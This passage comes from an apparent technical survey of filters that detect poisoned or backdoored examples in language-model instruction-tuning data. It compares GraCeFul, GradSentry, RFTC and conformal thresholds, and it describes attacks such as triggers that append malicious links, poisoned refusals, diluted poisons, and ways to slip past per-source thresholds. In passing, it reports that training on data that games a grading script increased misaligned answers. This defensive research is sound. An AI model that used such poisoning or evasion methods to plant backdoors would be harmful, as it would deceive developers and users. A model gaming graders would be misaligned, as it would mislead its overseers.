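4. Group the examples into exactly two clusters by cosine similarity.
5. Delete the smaller cluster.

The tests used four question-answering datasets (WebQA, FreebaseQA, NQ and CoQA). The researchers poisoned 10% of each by adding a trigger to the input and following the correct answer with a sentence that invited the user to click a malicious link. With Llama-2-7B, GraCeFul found 87–89% of the poisoned examples on WebQA and at least 98% on the other three datasets. It deleted almost no clean examples, and the attack success rate fell to zero on all four. Gradients from the last attention layer worked about as well as those from the output layer, but with gradients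 from the first layer, the attacks still succeeded 60–99% of the time.

Like activation clustering, GraCeFul always produces two clusters, but it also always deletes one of them. This works well if the poisons are the most distinct group in the data. If there are no poisons, the filter splits the clean examples and deletes one of the groups. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues ran GraCeFul on clean data, it deleted 48% of WebQA, although it had deleted almost no clean examples from that dataset when poisons were present.

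In a mixture, the filter could make the same mistake even with poisons in the data. Code uses different tokens from conversation, so its gradients have large entries in different rows, and the clearest division may well be between domains. If the two clusters in Tülu 3 were code and everything else, the filter would delete all the code and keep every poison outside it. The result also depends on how the algorithm measures the distance between groups. Some methods tend to separate a few very strange examples first, and the filter would then delete almost nothing.

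A test with several poisons suggests two clusters can be too few even for one kind of task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, ran GraCeFul on CoQA and on samples of two Chinese–English translation datasets. Two of their attacks, one with rare words and one with pairs of interjections, used three different triggers, each with its own appended sentence. The third used a sentence structure as its trigger and only one appended sentence.

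| Dataset | Rare words: recall | Interjections: recall | Sentence structure: recall | Clean examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 (translation) | 49% | 34% | 98% | 2–4% |
| WMT18 (translation) | 84% | 100% | 99% | 4% |
| CoQA | 100% | 67% | 100% | 17–21% |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures to noise and to GraCeFul's assumption of a single trigger. The second explanation fits the results on IWSLT2017, but it can't be complete because the filter found every interjection poison on WMT18. The clean losses on CoQA are also much higher than in the original tests. The two teams used different attacks and versions of Llama-2, so the cause is unclear.

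GraCeFul also scales poorly to large datasets. Clustering Tülu 3 could require about 440 billion pairwise distances, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran out of memory on their full translation data. Splitting the data is risky, because recall fell to 47–79% when *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divided WebQA among ten organisations that each filtered their own share.

### GradSentry and spectral entropy

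GradSentry gives each gradient a score of its own, without comparing it to other gradients. The score measures whether the gradient points mainly in one direction or spreads over many. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the strengths of these patterns. GradSentry takes the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns, computes the 16 largest singular values and divides each by their total:

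qⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆).

The score is the normalised spectral entropy

H = −(1/log 16) · Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ.

H is 0 if one singular value accounts for the total and 1 if all 16 are equal. Multiplying the gradient by a constant does not change H, so summing the loss over tokens gives the same result as averaging it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score high because each one has to teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and response, which spreads its gradient over more directions.

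To set a threshold, the filter then draws a smooth curve through the distribution of scores, finds the peaks closest to 0 and to 1, and takes the lowest point between them. If the curve has no clear pair of peaks, the filter uses 0.7. It deletes every example that scores above the threshold.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues compared GradSentry with CUBE and GraCeFul on the same four datasets, again with Llama-2-7B and 10% poison. The four attacks used rare words, a fixed sentence, words in two parts of the input, and a biblical writing style as triggers, and all appended the same malicious sentence to the answer. The table shows the range over the four attacks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

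| Dataset | CUBE: recall | CUBE: F1 | GraCeFul: recall | GraCeFul: F1 | GradSentry: recall | GradSentry: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 49–53% | 89–90% | 94–95% | 100% | 70–73% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 37–40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8–99.9% |
| CoQA | 98–100% | 31–50% | 99–100% | 99.5–100% | 100% | 99.6–99.7% |
| NQ | 100% | 35–71% | 98–99.6% | 99–99.8% | 100% | 97–98% |

All three filters reduced the attack success rate to zero or nearly zero, so they differ mainly in how much clean data they remove. Judging by GradSentry's scores on WebQA, more than 40% of the examples it flagged were clean, or about 8–10% of all clean examples. On the same dataset, GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples but removed almost no clean ones.

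GradSentry found every poisoned example at every tested poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, but its average F1 was only 82% at rates of 5% or less. It takes 20–50 milliseconds per example. At that speed, scoring Tülu 3 would take 5 to 13 hours, and probably longer because its responses are much longer than the answers in these tests.

In the clean-only test, CUBE kept an average of 73.38% of the data, GraCeFul 79.37% and GradSentry 97.17%. The table shows the share of each dataset that the filters deleted.

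| Dataset | Deleted by CUBE | Deleted by GraCeFul | Deleted by GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 21% | 48% | 11% |
| FreebaseQA | 34% | 4% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 43% | 22% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 9% | 8% | 0.6% |

Zhao, Xu and colleagues suggest that the two clustering filters force some clean examples into abnormal groups, especially when the clean data are diverse. Each of these datasets contains a single kind of question answering, so losses of 43% for CUBE on CoQA and 48% for GraCeFul on WebQA are a bad sign for mixtures. GradSentry's results look much more promising, but they may depend on nearly all the clean answers in these datasets being very short, which isn't true of most mixtures.

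### Does GradSentry measure poison or length?

The gradient is a sum of one term per token, and each term, being the product of one column and one row, contributes at most one non-zero singular value. If the loss covers only the response, an answer of T tokens therefore has at most T non-zero singular values. Entropy is highest when they are all equal, which gives

H ≤ log T / log 16

for answers of up to 16 tokens. The limit is 0.5 for 4 tokens and 0.75 for 8. Using only part of the gradient doesn't change this, because each term still contributes at most one singular value.

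On FreebaseQA, the thresholds that best separated clean from poisoned examples were between 0.755 and 0.758. An answer of 8 tokens or fewer can't reach them, whatever it contains. Wu, Cheng and colleagues count an average of 4.8 to 5.6 tokens per answer in the four datasets. The malicious sentence adds roughly a dozen more, which makes the answer long enough to reach the thresholds. GradSentry might therefore be separating short answers from longer ones.

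To illustrate how large this effect could be, suppose each singular value is 80% of the one before it, for both clean and poisoned examples.

| Tokens in the response | Highest possible score | Score in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 16 or more | 1 | 0.85 |

A clean answer of 5 tokens scores 0.56, and the same answer with the malicious sentence scores 0.85. A threshold of 0.755 separates them, although the calculation doesn't depend on whether a response is poisoned. A clean program of 300 tokens also scores 0.85, so the filter would delete it.

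Several published results fit this explanation. GradSentry performed almost equally well against all four triggers within each dataset, as one would expect if the score depended on the shared sentence in the response. WebQA was the hardest dataset, and its training prompt is an instruction to list all correct answers. A question such as "Which countries border Slovakia?" has five correct answers, so some clean responses must be long enough to pass the threshold.

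The test of an attacker who knows the method doesn't rule out response length as the explanation either. Zhao, Xu and colleagues added ordinary sentences to the poisoned inputs and kept only the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious sentence. GradSentry still found every poisoned example. But the poisoned responses remained much longer than typical clean ones, and if the loss covers only the response, the sentences added to the inputs add no terms to the gradient.

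The argument depends on which tokens the loss covers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues sum over the tokens of "one sequence" and don't say whether this includes the prompt. If it does, every example in these datasets has far more than 16 scored tokens, and the limit has no effect. The thresholds suggest, though only indirectly, that the prompt is excluded, because they are nearly the same for FreebaseQA and CoQA even though CoQA's inputs are more than five times as long.

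Even if the loss covers only responses, a long response won't necessarily score high. Tokens that the model predicts confidently contribute little to the gradient, so the gradient of repetitive code could have a few strong directions and many weak ones. A researcher could test whether length explains the scores by appending a harmless sentence of the same length to clean answers. If their scores rose as much as the poisoned answers' scores, GradSentry would mostly be measuring length.

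Code, proofs and most chat responses have far more than 16 tokens, so in a mixture that includes them, the limit would no longer keep clean examples below the threshold. If the mixture also contained many one-word labels, the two peaks in the distribution could be short and long responses, and the filter would delete the long ones. It would also miss some poisons with short responses. The responses in Wan and colleagues' James Bond poisons are labels of about one word, so they could score no higher than about 0.25, even with an extra token to mark the end of the text. These are deductions from the formula, and nobody has yet tested GradSentry on a mixture of long and short responses.

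The choice of layer is another uncertainty. In a test on Llama-2-7B, the output layer gave an F1 of 99.8%, but many early and middle layers gave about 18%, the score a filter would get by flagging every example when 10% are poisoned.

### RFTC and the wording of responses

If poisoned responses share a sentence, a filter can search for that sentence directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed RFTC, which does this in two stages.

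The first stage compares each response with a reference model's output for the same input. The filter splits the response into sentences and measures what share of the two-word sequences in each sentence also occur in the reference output. It uses the lowest share as the score for the whole response, so that it can catch a single odd sentence in a long text. The filter treats a response that scores below 10% as suspicious. The reference model can be small. For translation, the researchers used one with 78 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the model they were protecting.

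The second stage clusters the suspicious responses. It first turns each one into a list of word weights with TF-IDF, a standard formula that gives high weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. For question answering, the text includes the question as well as the answer. The filter then runs k-means with up to ten clusters, keeps the cluster whose members differ most from each other and deletes the rest. The reasoning is that poisoned responses vary less than normal ones because they repeat the attacker's words.

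Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested RFTC on IWSLT2017, WMT18 and CoQA. In CoQA, they appended sentences such as "But this is a wrong answer" to the poisoned responses. Recall was 96–99.8% on the translation datasets and 96–98% on CoQA. The false-positive rate rounded to 0.0% throughout, and the attack success rate fell to zero. But with only 1% poison in a sample of 10,000 translations, recall for one of the rare-word attacks was 65%.

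Both stages were necessary. The first stage alone flagged 11–15% of the clean translations. The second stage alone deleted 23–44% of the clean examples when the sample contained 1% poison, though almost none at 2% or 5%. The first stage helps by removing most of the clean examples, so the poisons make up a larger share of what the second stage clusters.

On clean data, RFTC deleted 4.7% of IWSLT2017, 0.04% of WMT18 and 9.4% of CoQA. The rise from 0.0% on CoQA resembles GraCeFul's result on WebQA. Without poisoned examples, clean examples form the compact clusters, and the rule still keeps only one cluster.

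The first stage may not transfer well to an instruction mixture. Translation and short factual answers leave little room for variation, so a good reference model often uses the same words as the dataset. But two good answers to a request for advice may have hardly any two-word sequences in common. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing responses is difficult for open-ended tasks. Judging each response by its lowest-scoring sentence also makes long responses more likely to be flagged. If each clean sentence had an independent 5% chance of falling below the threshold, the filter would flag 5% of clean one-sentence responses but 64% of clean 20-sentence responses.

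Most of a mixture could therefore reach the second stage, where the clusters might well correspond to domains and languages. Python programs repeat words such as "def" and "return", and Thai responses share almost no vocabulary with English ones. A rule that keeps only the loosest cluster would probably keep general conversation and delete much of the rest.

RFTC is especially likely to mistake standard refusals for poisoned data because it treats compact groups of similar responses as a sign of poisoning. Thousands of responses that begin with the same apology would form such a group, though including the requests in the text would loosen it somewhat because harmful requests cover many topics. A reference model without safety training would try to answer a harmful request, making the dataset's refusal look suspicious, but if the reference model refused in similar words, the refusal would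 pass the first stage.

With a reference model of the second kind, RFTC might distinguish legitimate refusals from poisoned refusals of harmless requests. The reference model would answer the harmless requests, so the poisoned refusals would fail the comparison, while most legitimate refusals would pass. This would require a reference model that refuses the right requests in nearly the same words as the dataset. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not test RFTC on refusals.

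### Influence functions

An influence function uses gradients to estimate how much removing one training example would change the model's predictions on chosen test inputs. In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Li (2025) reverses the meaning of the test inputs, for example by adding "Not:". Li expects the influence of clean examples to reverse too, while that of the strongest poisons stays the same. With one such change and the small language model T5-small, the method flagged 653 examples from a set of sentiment and similar tasks, but only 23 of them were poisoned. Combining six changes worked much better on 1,000 film-review sentences with 3.3% poison. One rule reached 100% recall and 66% precision, and another reached 91% recall and 100% precision. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 1% poison, a version with one change ranked 6 poisons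 in its top 10 examples and 15 in its top 100. A simpler version on the larger TinyLlama model had 100% recall but 5.9% precision with 5% poison, so it flagged about 85% of the data. Each of these tests used one kind of task or a few related ones, and it is hard to see how to reverse the meaning of a coding request or a greeting. The method is also slow, taking up to four hours on one GPU to score the 1,000 sentences. At that rate, scoring Tülu 3 would take about 3,800 hours, even with a model as small as T5-small.

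## Poisons that are not outliers in any dataset

Mixing sources can make a filter miss poison, but some poisoned examples are not outliers by the filter's measure even when all the clean data come from one source. Setting a separate threshold for each source would not catch them.

### A test on mathematics alone

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on data from a single domain, with 100 poisoned examples added to 5,040 clean ones from OpenMathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems with solutions. Each poisoned instruction asks for a question on a topic such as factoring, and the response is a mathematics question. A model trained on these examples becomes more likely to repeat other contributors' questions. With Qwen2.5-14B, the share of clean training questions that the researchers could recover almost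 word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%.

The detectors measure different things:

- CVDD learns several "context vectors" from the words in the dataset, which *DATE* (2021) describes as topic centroids. A text gets a high score if its words lie far from these centroids on average.
- DATE, introduced in the paper of that name, trains a model on tasks such as working out how a program has altered a text, as *NLP-ADBench* (2024) explains. A text gets a high score if it departs from the language patterns the model has learned.
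- SIK, from *Text Anomaly Detection with Simplified Isolation Kernel* (2025), converts each text's embedding into a sparse list of features. It belongs to a family of methods that look for points that are easy to separate from the rest.

Furukawa and Oprea ran each detector on the instructions, on the responses and on the pairs. Each time they removed duplicates and flagged the highest-scoring 2%, which was about the true share of poison. The table gives recall, with precision in brackets.

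| Detector | Instructions | Responses | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 39% (37%) | 14% (14%) |
| DATE | 40% (2%) | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2% (2%) | 0% |

Five of the nine combinations found no poison, and SIK's 2% on responses is what random flagging would achieve. The best F1 was 0.378, for CVDD on responses. A language model that judged the quality and safety of each pair did no better than chance. It flagged about 235 examples, four of them poisoned, judging by its precision of 1.7% and recall of 4.1%.

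DATE's 40% on instructions is less impressive than it looks, because the 100 poisoned examples share only five instructions, one for each topic. After duplicates were removed, DATE apparently flagged two of the five, along with about 100 clean instructions. Removing duplicates also hid the fact that each of the five appeared 20 times in the training data. Judging by the reported figures, nearly all the clean instructions were unique, so counting repeated instructions would probably have exposed this attack, at least until the attacker varied the wording.

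Furukawa and Oprea attribute the low detection rates to poisons that resemble ordinary examples from the same domain. The poisons do resemble them in subject matter, but the poisoned responses pose problems, while the clean ones solve them. This may be why CVDD did best on responses. The instruction in a clean pair also contains a problem, so the difference is smaller when the detector processes the whole pair.

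The test covers only one threshold and one attack, and many poisons may have ranked just below the top 2%. Still, mixing cannot explain the misses, because every clean example was mathematics. Mixing in chat data might make detection harder, since a request for an exam question would be normal there.

### Why every filter needs an assumption

A person could describe how those poisoned examples differ from the clean ones, but none of the three detectors measures that difference directly. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no detector can work without assumptions about the clean data or the attack. Their argument concerns image classifiers and runs roughly as follows:

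1. Classical statistics can detect corrupted data if one knows the general shape of the clean data, for example that they follow something like a normal distribution.
2. Nobody has such a description of natural images.
3. An attacker can choose a natural feature as the trigger. The researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the label "cat" unchanged. A model trained on these pictures tended to label other images "cat" when they contained a hat.
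4. Clean data already contain features that act like triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes "deer" more likely.
5. A dataset in which many cats wear hats could therefore come from an attacker or from people who like to photograph cats in hats. The data could be the same in both cases, so a filter needs some further assumption to tell them apart.

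The argument also applies to text. If most reviews that mention James Bond are positive, an attacker may have written them, or the critics may have enjoyed the films.

Khaddaj and colleagues then identify the assumptions behind existing defences. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the model's hidden representations. Some others assume that every feature the model needs appears in more clean examples than the attacker can poison. The researchers consider this second assumption unrealistic because many useful features are rare.

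### The backdoor as the strongest feature

Their own assumption is that the backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly k training examples contain it. The output here measures how strongly the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is the change from one more such example:

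s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The assumption is that, at k = αp, the trigger is stronger by some margin δ than every other feature that appears in the same number of examples, p. Here α is the share of the data used in each training run. The reasoning is that a model trained without poison responds weakly to the trigger and one trained on all p poisoned examples responds strongly, so the response must rise steeply somewhere between zero and p poisoned examples.

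Khaddaj and colleagues estimated strength by training 100,000 small models on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much each training image affects the model's output on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly support each other. In most settings they deleted the top 10% of images by this measure.

The experiments covered eight combinations of attack and poisoning rate. After filtering, accuracy on triggered images was 83–85% in all eight, up from as little as 11%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Activation clustering hardly changed accuracy on triggered images in any of the four dirty-label settings.

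The assumption initially failed in one setting, a dirty-label attack with 5% poison. Half of the dataset already contained enough poisoned images to teach the backdoor fully, so adding another made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Ranking images by estimated trigger strength gave an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised it to 0.99. The researchers could diagnose this problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a developer would not know this.

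A mixture could also break the assumption by containing a clean feature stronger than the trigger. For example, the 240 examples in Tülu 3 from hardcoded prompts teach facts the model could not otherwise know, such as its own name. A few copies could completely change its answers to those prompts. If an attacker added 240 examples that only slightly favour a brand, the hardcoded examples would probably be the stronger group, and the filter would delete them first. Examples that teach an unfamiliar format for calling tools could cause the same problem.

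Khaddaj and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a stronger feature would make an even more effective trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the attacker's weaker one. This reply works if the aim is to find whatever could be used to manipulate the model, but it doesn't help a developer who wants the model to know its name and so needs to keep one strong feature while removing another.

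Clean data from one source can also contain strong features, but a mixture will usually contain more of them. With either kind of data, the method would require tuning a language model 100,000 times to filter one dataset, which few developers could do.

### Attacks on the smallest group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks that target one natural group within the data, such as film reviews of a certain type. These attacks need no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to make errors on ordinary members of that group. The simplest attack uses inputs like those in the group but changes their labels.

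They prove that such an attack can always succeed under three conditions:

- The data come from k groups that do not overlap, and the learner knows which group each example belongs to.
- There are only two possible labels.
- The learner works like the idealised classifier of Gupta and colleagues: it gives every member of a group that group's most common label and ignores the other groups.

For any dataset of n examples that meets these conditions, an attacker needs to add at most n/k examples to leave the learner with less than a 50% chance of returning its original classifier. The attacker copies the smallest group and reverses its labels. The k groups average n/k examples each, so the smallest has at most n/k. Each input in that group now appears equally often with both labels, and nothing in the data indicates which copy is genuine. This only produces a tie, so the attacker may need one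 more example to break it.

The n/k bound is often much larger than the number of poisoned examples the attack needs, because the smallest group may be far smaller than average. In one of the paper's examples, a dataset has 1,000 examples and five groups, and the smallest group supplies 1% of the data on average. The bound allows up to 200 poisoned examples, but 20 are enough with over 99% probability.

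The result depends on what counts as a group. If the 19 sources of Tülu 3 were the groups, the bound would be about 49,000 examples, which is too many to be alarming. But a model may treat much smaller sets as groups, such as examples that share a language, topic or type of request. If the 240 hardcoded examples formed one group, about 240 poisons would be enough. More varied data tend to have more groups, so a mixture may be easier to attack than a uniform dataset of the same size.

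Even a uniform dataset contains groups that can be attacked separately. Jagielski and colleagues divided a set of film reviews into 100 clusters and attacked individual clusters by adding examples labelled with the wrong sentiment. They did the same with photographs of faces labelled by gender. The table shows how two filters performed on the worst-hit group in each dataset. The attacker added one poison per clean example in the group of photographs and two per clean example in the group of reviews.

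| Data and filter | Poisons found | Training data deleted | Accuracy lost on the group, unfiltered | Accuracy lost on the group, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22 points | 19 points |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45% | 15% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Reviews, activation clustering | 45% | 31.1% | 51 points | 48 points |
| Reviews, spectral signatures | 13% | 15% | 51 points | 52 points |

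On the reviews, spectral signatures found slightly fewer poisons than random deletion would have. Activation clustering found every poisoned photograph, but accuracy on the group barely recovered. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to the filter deleting a quarter of the training set.

Language models do not satisfy the third condition, because they can apply what they learn from one group to others, as in the earlier example of refusals in Welsh. The experiments also suggest that the theorem is too pessimistic, since no group's accuracy fell to zero even with twice as many poisons as clean examples. The theorem applies only to fully automatic defences, because a person who checks the group's answers has information that is not in the training data.

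### Poisons that need clean data

The attacks described so far add examples that do harm directly. The diluted poisons of Clarke and colleagues, mentioned earlier with loss filters, do little or no harm until they are mixed with clean data.

In their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They removed every response that was not a plain list of integers, so the responses contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists. It never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When they added 100,000 clean lists made for other users or for no named user to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

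The extra training steps do not explain the change, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German answers.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. The table shows how often each model displayed the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Unwanted behaviour | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
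| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers as if from the 19th century, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, after training on examples that game a grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Labels a marked digit "7" (small image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the third experiment, every training set had 970 examples, so the mixed version had a stronger effect with a fifth as many poisons. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so this effect is much smaller than the others.

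The researchers explain the results with a simple regression model. It predicts that the trained model will show a fraction L of the behaviour when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, but 100,000 unrelated examples leave it at 0.03.

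Tests with different clean data are broadly consistent with this. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with Alpaca examples, the model gave no German answers. When they replaced only half, the rate, which had been 33.6%, dropped to 28.4% with one set of Alpaca responses and to 10.4% with another. In the grading-script experiment, Alpaca alone raised the rate of misaligned answers to 9.7%, while school mathematics had no such effect. Adding other sources to a mixture may therefore weaken such a poison, but not necessarily neutralise it, if the mixture still contains clean examples of the same task.

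This is a basic problem for any filter that scores each example independently of the rest of the dataset. Adding the 100,000 clean lists raises the rate of German answers by 72 percentage points but does not change the GPT-2 perplexity of any poisoned list, so perplexity cannot indicate whether the poisoned lists will do harm.

Loss and hidden representations depend on the other training data, but they measure how well an example fits, not what the model learns from the contrast between two groups. The trigger name, Michael, does not stand out by frequency either, because half of the clean prompts contain one of ten other names, and each of those names appears in about 5,000 prompts, as Michael does. A clustering filter might still group the prompts that mention Michael, but it would probably find ten similar groups for the other names.

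These experiments show what models learn but don't measure how well filters perform, and the language models were small. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned lists to work. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned lists produced some German answers and 400 produced none. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also reports poisoned instruction data that survived several dataset-level defences.

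### The same refusal as poison and as safety data

A refusal is easy to recognise, but it can be impossible to classify as poisoned or clean without seeing the instruction. In the refusal attack from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, GPT-3.5 writes a plausible reason for each refusal. A model trained on these examples declined to name the largest US state, saying "I do not have access to real-time information", which would be a reasonable reply to a question about today's weather.

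A refusal to help build a bomb is useful safety data, but the same words in reply to a request for a cake recipe would be poison. Sometimes the right answer also depends on the model. A refusal to describe a photograph is correct for a text-only model but wrong for one that can process images.

The researchers measured the perplexity and coherence of 5,200 refusals of this kind and 5,200 copies of one handwritten refusal. They computed perplexity with the language model Vicuna-7B. Coherence is the similarity between the embeddings of the instruction and the response, so a higher value means the two are more closely related.

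| Responses | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 3.90 | 0.62 |
| Refusals written by GPT-3.5 | 3.68 | 0.59 |
| One handwritten refusal, repeated | 8.32 | 0.04 |

Like BenchDoor's fluent poisons, the refusals written by GPT-3.5 are slightly more predictable than the original answers. They are also almost as closely related to their instructions. Neither average suggests a filter could separate them from the clean data. The repeated refusal would be easy to find on both measures, but so might a standard safety refusal that doesn't mention the request. A coherence filter could therefore delete legitimate safety examples and keep the more sophisticated GPT-3.5 refusals.

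As a group, the poisoned refusals look different from the original answers. MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text match, gives them a score of 0.34, where identical collections score 1. But this comparison requires the original answers and a list of which examples were poisoned, and a developer has neither. In Tülu 3, 5,200 poisoned refusals would equal less than 5% of the existing safety and non-compliance examples, many of which are legitimate refusals. To find the poisoned ones, a filter would have to judge whether each request deserved a refusal rather than measure how unusual the example is.

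## Scoring within each source and against trusted data

Some poisoned examples look ordinary by every measure, but a filter misses others only because it compares them with the wrong clean data. A developer can instead compare each example with its own source, its nearest neighbours, a second model's predictions or data known to be clean.

### A separate threshold for each source

In the invented four-source mixture, a pooled threshold of 3.34 deleted 5% of the clean examples and caught 36% of the poisons in the chat data. Deleting the top 5% of each source removes the same number of clean examples but spreads the deletions differently across the sources.

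| Source | Within-source threshold | Clean examples deleted, pooled | Clean examples deleted, within-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.66 | 20 | 2,500 |
| Mathematics | 1.99 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Code | 3.82 | 4,969 | 1,000 |
| Safety | 2.86 | 11 | 250 |

The lower chat threshold raises recall on the chat poisons from 36% to 91%. Recall is now also 91% for equally unusual poisons in mathematics or code. The safety data lose more clean examples than before, which may matter because there are only 5,000 of them.

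An attacker can exploit these thresholds by choosing which source to poison. Suppose the attacker submits the same chat-like poisons to the code dataset. Their scores are still N(3.2, 0.4), but the threshold is now 3.82, so recall is about 6%. The pooled threshold would have found 36% of them in either dataset. A developer could reduce this problem by grouping examples by content, so that the chat threshold applies to conversations in a code dataset. But the higher code threshold would still apply to a poison that passes for code.

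Source labels can also be too coarse, which recreates the pooling problem within a single source. If a tenth of the chat source were coding requests that scored like code, its 5% threshold would rise from 2.66 to about 3.05, and recall on the chat poisons would fall from 91% to 65%.

The developer can delete a different share of each source. If outsiders could contribute only to the chat data, the 5,000 clean examples the developer is willing to lose could all come from that source. The developer would then delete 10% of the clean chat examples and find about 96% of the poisons.

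When the threshold is a fixed share of the data, a small source can also contain more poisons than the filter deletes. If an attacker adds 100 poisons to a source with 300 clean examples, deleting the top 5% removes 20 examples, so recall cannot exceed 20% even if the score ranks every poison above every clean example. A threshold set on separate clean data would avoid this limit.

When source labels are missing, a developer might cluster the data and set a threshold in each cluster. But if the poisoned examples form their own cluster, removing 5% of each cluster would leave 95% of them in the data. Bi and colleagues warn that a clustering algorithm divides even uniform data into groups and can make the differences between those groups look large. Small groups are especially unreliable because they are easy to find by chance and hard to measure.

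Partial pooling is a compromise that moves the estimate for a small group towards the overall estimate. Applying it to thresholds would make the result for a tiny source less erratic, but would also bring back some of the error from pooling. Moving a small safety source's threshold towards the chat threshold would probably do less harm than moving it towards the threshold for the whole mixture.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

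Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that can set a threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains how to use it for outlier detection. The developer scores n clean examples that played no part in designing the score, and sets the threshold at the

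⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest

of those scores, where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate and the brackets mean rounding up. A new clean example is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most α.

The guarantee holds for clean data as a whole, so one source can still lose far more than its share. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes *Mondrian* conformal prediction, which compares each example only with calibration examples from its own group. This gives every group its own threshold and guarantee.

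Each group then needs at least 19 clean calibration examples for α = 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the highest calibration score, so the filter cannot delete anything. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) derives the same limit for a more general method. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) expresses it in terms of the p-value, which measures how surprising an example would be if it were clean. With n calibration examples, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1). Identifying a few extreme poisons with high confidence is therefore difficult without a lot of clean data.

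Small groups also lose some precision to rounding. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) calculates this effect for groups of 32 and 355 calibration points. Applied to a filter with α = 10%, its results mean the false-positive rate could be as low as about 7% for the smaller group and 9.7% for the larger.

A bigger difficulty is that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 examples and α = 5%, the threshold is the highest clean score, which varies a lot from one set to another. About one set in twenty would produce a filter that deletes more than 14% of clean examples. With 999 examples, the share of clean examples deleted would stay within about 1.4 percentage points of 5% for 95% of calibration sets. A developer who wanted that precision for each of the 19 sources in Tülu 3 would need about 19,000 verified examples.

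The calibration examples must also resemble the clean data in their source. A developer who sets the code threshold using only short, simple programs might then delete clean programs that are long and difficult.

Undetected poisons in the calibration set raise the threshold. In the invented chat data, recall falls from 91% to 90% if 1% of the calibration examples are poisoned, to 77% if 5% are, and to 49% if 10% are. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies this problem and proposes removing likely outliers from the calibration set before setting the threshold.

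Contamination of the trusted data can also increase false alarms. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests a way to find customers who are trying to copy a language model. The detector compares batches of queries sent to the model with a pool of benign queries. When attackers' queries made up 1% of the pool, the false-positive rate stayed at 1.1%, but recall on batches with 5% malicious queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% and 10% contamination, clean batches began to look abnormal because the pool had become a mixture of benign and malicious queries.

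Even with perfect calibration data, the conformal guarantee covers only false positives. A score that ranks poisoned examples at random would satisfy it at α = 5% but find only 5% of them. Conformal thresholds can keep deletions in a mixed dataset from concentrating in one source, but they don't make the score better at separating poisoned examples from clean ones.

### Comparing examples with their neighbours

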